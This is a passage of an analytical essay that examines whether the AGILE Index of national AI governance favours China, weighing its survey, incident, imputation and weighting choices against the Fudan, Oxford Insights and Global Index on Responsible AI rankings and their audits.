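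The first edition is awkward for the argument. Largely the same people, with the same national grant, put the United States first.

### Public trust as a measure of governance

China led the 2024 pillar for governance effectiveness with 82 points, and India came second with 66. China averaged 64.0 on the other three pillars. The United States can have scored no more than 66 on effectiveness, so it must have averaged at least 74.4 on the others. Without the effectiveness pillar, the American lead over China would have been more than 10 points instead of 3.8.

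Of the pillar's several components, public opinion is the most doubtful measure of governance. For the 2025 edition, Zeng and colleagues used an Ipsos survey that asked people, for example, whether they trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, and whether AI products excite them.

There is a case for counting the answers, because people are more likely to benefit from a technology they trust. Zeng and colleagues cite a passage of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics that treats trust as one of the aims of transparency. Indexes from outside China use similar measures. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool has a section on public opinion, and the team took some of its 2024 trust figures from an index by Tortoise Media, a British company.

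Trust can be high for reasons that have little to do with governance. In the 2025 edition, it was high in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Mexico, and low in Sweden, France, Belgium, Canada and the United States. Trust tended to fall as income rose, even though rich countries are well ahead on governance instruments. If good rules produced trust, one would expect the two to rise together.

The measure also does not account for justified distrust. Where companies handle personal data badly, the public has good reason to be suspicious, but that suspicion lowers the country's score.

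In the 2025 edition, survey answers account for only about 5% of the total score. If China led the United States by 40 points on every survey indicator, the overall gap between them would shift by about two points in China's favour, which could still change who ranks first if their scores were close.

The sample is also a weakness, because Ipsos surveyed only adults under 75 who are online. This probably leaves out a larger share of the population in China and India than in Sweden, and the people left out are likely to be older and poorer. It is hard to say whether they are less enthusiastic about AI.

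### Other choices that may help China

Recorded AI incidents, the heaviest single indicator, count against a country. An incident enters the databases only if somebody reports it publicly, so a country with a censored press may look safer than it is. Language probably matters too. Zeng and colleagues gave these shares of the incidents involving the 14 countries of the 2024 edition:

| Country | Share of recorded incidents |
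|---|---|
| United States | 67% |
| China | 9.3% |
| United Kingdom | 6.5% |
| India | 3.7% |
| Canada | 3.5% |
| Germany | 2.6% |
| France | 1.3% |
| Japan | 1.2% |

Canada has a much smaller economy than Germany or Japan but more recorded incidents than either, which suggests that the databases cover incidents in English-speaking countries more fully. China's share of incidents also looks low given the size of its AI sector, which accounted for 10% to 33% of the 14-country total on five of eight measures of development.

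If so, the distortion favours China over the United States, but it also helps Germany, France and Japan, and it comes largely from outside databases such as the OECD's. China had the second-highest count, so its score for the number of incidents was probably already poor. Its score on the other half of the indicator, which relates incidents to GDP, could fall more.

The governance-instruments pillar could also favour China, less visibly and without anyone intending it. Zeng and colleagues filled in almost all of it, nearly a quarter of the total score, by reading public documents. Researchers in Beijing know which Chinese ministry issues what, and they will find a Chinese standard or guideline that a foreign team would miss. They are less likely to find its equivalent in Turkish or Portuguese.

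In the 2024 edition, the stated source for ten of the pillar's indicators was a survey done with help from "local experts", apparently people in the countries concerned. The 2025 edition mentions only desk research. If the team stopped consulting experts abroad, its greater knowledge of China now affects the scores more.

China's advantage over the United States is probably small, though, because American documents are in English and easy to find. An index made outside China also supports a high mark for China's rules. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), which relied on researchers covering individual countries, gave China 50.9 for AI policy and the United States 51.1.

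About a tenth of AGILE's 2025 total depends on the number of papers and authors in a single bibliography, DBLP. Counting research volume favours China over most countries, but hardly over the United States, which produced 28% of the papers on AI governance, compared with China's 26%.

Open models are a clearer Chinese strength. Zeng and colleagues counted 2,014 influential Chinese models on the platform Hugging Face and 995 American ones. China's count was half of the total for all 40 countries. These numbers are puzzling because the appendix describes the sample as the top 1,000 trending models and datasets. The other openness indicator has the same weight and favours the United States, which made 30% of the contributions to popular AI projects on the code-sharing platform GitHub, compared with China's 9%.

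### Choices that cost China points

One dimension of the index measures the general quality of government, and it has as much weight as AI incidents. It is based partly on World Bank indicators of the rule of law, corruption, and citizens' freedom to speak and take part in politics. Zeng and colleagues place China towards the lower end of this dimension, and a team that wanted to flatter China would have been unlikely to choose such measures.

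However, the team reduced the weight of the World Bank data in 2025 by adding a third indicator to the dimension, for digital government and cybersecurity. The indicator that contains the World Bank's main governance scores fell from 6.3% to 4.2% of the total. That probably helped China, though the team may have had other reasons for the change.

Adjusting for population lowers China's score more. The country has about four times as many people as the United States, so with the same number of papers it would have a quarter as many per person. The per-person figure makes up half of the score for papers, researchers, patents, data centres and supercomputers. The adjustment lowers India's score in the same way.

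China also gets at most half marks for its draft AI law, and even that may be generous. Indonesia got no marks because it had plans but no published text, and Zeng and colleagues do not name the Chinese draft in their discussion of legislation. But a zero for the draft would lower China's total by only 0.6 points.

The list of international agreements and meetings is harder to reconcile with a wish to promote China. None of its nine entries is led by China, and one is a US-led meeting of AI safety institutes. The team left out the Chinese-led UN resolution on AI capacity-building, which Zeng has publicly praised. The Fudan team, by contrast, included an indicator for leading initiatives for the Global South, and China came first on it.

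### Gaps in the Chinese data

Some of AGILE's sources barely cover China. The index uses Google Trends to measure public discussion of AI and Facebook data to measure part of the gender gap in internet use, but China blocks both Google and Facebook. This doesn't necessarily lower China's score, because Google Trends measures a topic's share of searches, and the few people in China who get round the block may be unusually interested in technology.

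The team fills gaps with the average of a country's other scores in the same dimension, which could help China more. Zeng and colleagues do not say which Chinese values they filled in, but some are likely to be in the dimension on inclusion. Apart from the Facebook data and an indicator on the gender of researchers, that dimension relies on an OECD toolkit, and China is not an OECD member.

In the extreme case, China would have data only on the gender of its AI researchers. That indicator would then determine the score for the whole dimension and count for 5% of the total instead of the intended 1%.

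It is also one of the least reliable indicators for China, because the team guesses authors' gender from their names. In the 2024 edition, the software classified 32% of Chinese authors as male and 27% as female, and could not classify the rest. China came first with 1.2 men for every woman. Chinese names are hard to classify in Latin letters, which omit the characters that hint at gender. Random guesses would give a ratio close to one, so China's apparent balance may partly be an error.

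Counting all the unclassified Chinese authors as men would raise the ratio to 2.7, still better than in most of the 14 countries. But this doesn't correct for names the software misclassified.

AGILE also uses mathematics results from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, in its measure of AI literacy. Mainland China took part in the 2018 round only through Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, which are richer than most of the country. If the team used these regions' result for China as a whole, it overstated the national level.

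### The same choices in other countries

India shares several of China's advantages, including a public that is enthusiastic about AI, and it came second on effectiveness in 2024. Removing the effectiveness pillar, which looks the most favourable to China, would have lowered India's average by 6.0 points and China's by 4.5. India still came eleventh of 14 because it was weaker in AI development and governance instruments, so a trusting public is not enough to put a country near the top.

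EU members get full marks for the EU's AI Act, which gives them 0.6 points more than China gets for a draft. Several of them lose points on public opinion, and their AI sectors are small compared with those of China and the United States.

The United States gains most from private investment, data centres and supercomputers. It loses points for AI incidents, a sceptical public and not having signed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, one of the nine international texts and meetings the index counts. In 2024 it also scored low for a rich country on general quality of government. Together these measures offset much of its lead in technology, though none is an obvious pretext for marking the country down.

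### How other rankings place the two countries

Other rankings put the United States ahead of China, though they measure different things. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) produced the Government AI Readiness Index for the British consultancy Oxford Insights. Together with the Fudan index and the Global Index on Responsible AI, it gives this picture:

| Ranking | What it measures | United States | China |
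|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index 2025 | AI development, conditions for governance, rules, public attitudes and research | 2nd of 40 | 1st |
| Fudan index 2026 | Capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability | 1st of 40 | 2nd |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | How far a government can use AI to benefit the public | 1st of 195 | 8th |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | How far a government protects people's rights as AI spreads | 27th of 135 | 42nd |

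The Fudan index is the best test of whether a ranking will put China first just because it is Chinese. It groups 37 indicators into four equally weighted parts. The United States scored 77.5 overall and China 71.4. The United States led by far on capability, with 95.9 points, while China came first on inclusiveness, with 75.1 points to the United States' 60.4.

Some of the indicators suit China well, such as total renewable energy capacity and financing of digital infrastructure in poorer countries. Without the inclusiveness part, the American lead would have been 13 points instead of 6.

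Chinese rankings do not always put China first. The Fudan team built their framework on Chinese ideas and present their results as evidence for a Chinese approach to AI governance. China Daily reports that the central government and the city of Shanghai back their centre. They still ranked the United States first, as did the Peking University index of AI innovation.

Rankings made outside China can place it too low. Iida and colleagues write that theirs probably does, because the Chinese government discloses little and Chinese technology companies work largely apart from Western platforms. China rose from 23rd to 8th in their index in a year, but they had also redesigned the index, so the rise does not show how much China had changed.

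The Global Index on Responsible AI shows most clearly what AGILE leaves out. China and the United States have almost the same score on AI policy, but the United States scored 9.8 points higher overall. About 7 of those points come from "enabling conditions", such as the rule of law, access to public information and data protection. Another 1.5 points come from the work of civil society organisations, for which AGILE has no indicator.

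Adams and colleagues also deduct up to a tenth of a country's score if its government uses AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass biometric surveillance or predictive policing. The published scores imply that China received the full deduction, for at least four kinds of misuse, and the United States a smaller one, for two. China lost 4.8 points and the United States lost 4.0. AGILE has no such penalty, which spares China embarrassment, but adding one of this size would barely change the gap between the two countries.

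### How well the rankings were checked

A ranking can look precise even when its order depends on a few arbitrary decisions. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical "pre-audit" that tested for this by recalculating the ranking in 47 ways, using different weights, scales and averaging methods. The auditing tool was adapted from one developed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

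From 13 of the simpler variants, they published a range of ranks for each country:

| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| India | 46 | 37–55 |

The American and Chinese ranges do not overlap, so the United States stays ahead of China in all of these variants. China and India could easily swap ranks. China's published rank is close to the best in its range, and other reasonable choices would have put it much lower.

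Adeleke and colleagues call the pre-audit independent. However, Daniela Benavente, a co-author of the methodology, is thanked in the main report for her "statistical review of the Index", so the reviewer may have been close to the team. A test of this kind also cannot detect every home-country bias, because it shows whether the ranking depends on the weights but not whether researchers judged each country's laws fairly.

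Zeng and colleagues say that experiments kept their 2024 method for filling in missing scores from raising or lowering a country's score too much. Neither edition describes an outside audit, a recalculation with other weights or a range of possible ranks. The most informative test of China's first place would be to recalculate the 2025 scores without the survey questions and the filled-in values, and then with other weights for incidents and for the effectiveness pillar. Outsiders could attempt at least part of this with the supporting data the team offers on the index's website.
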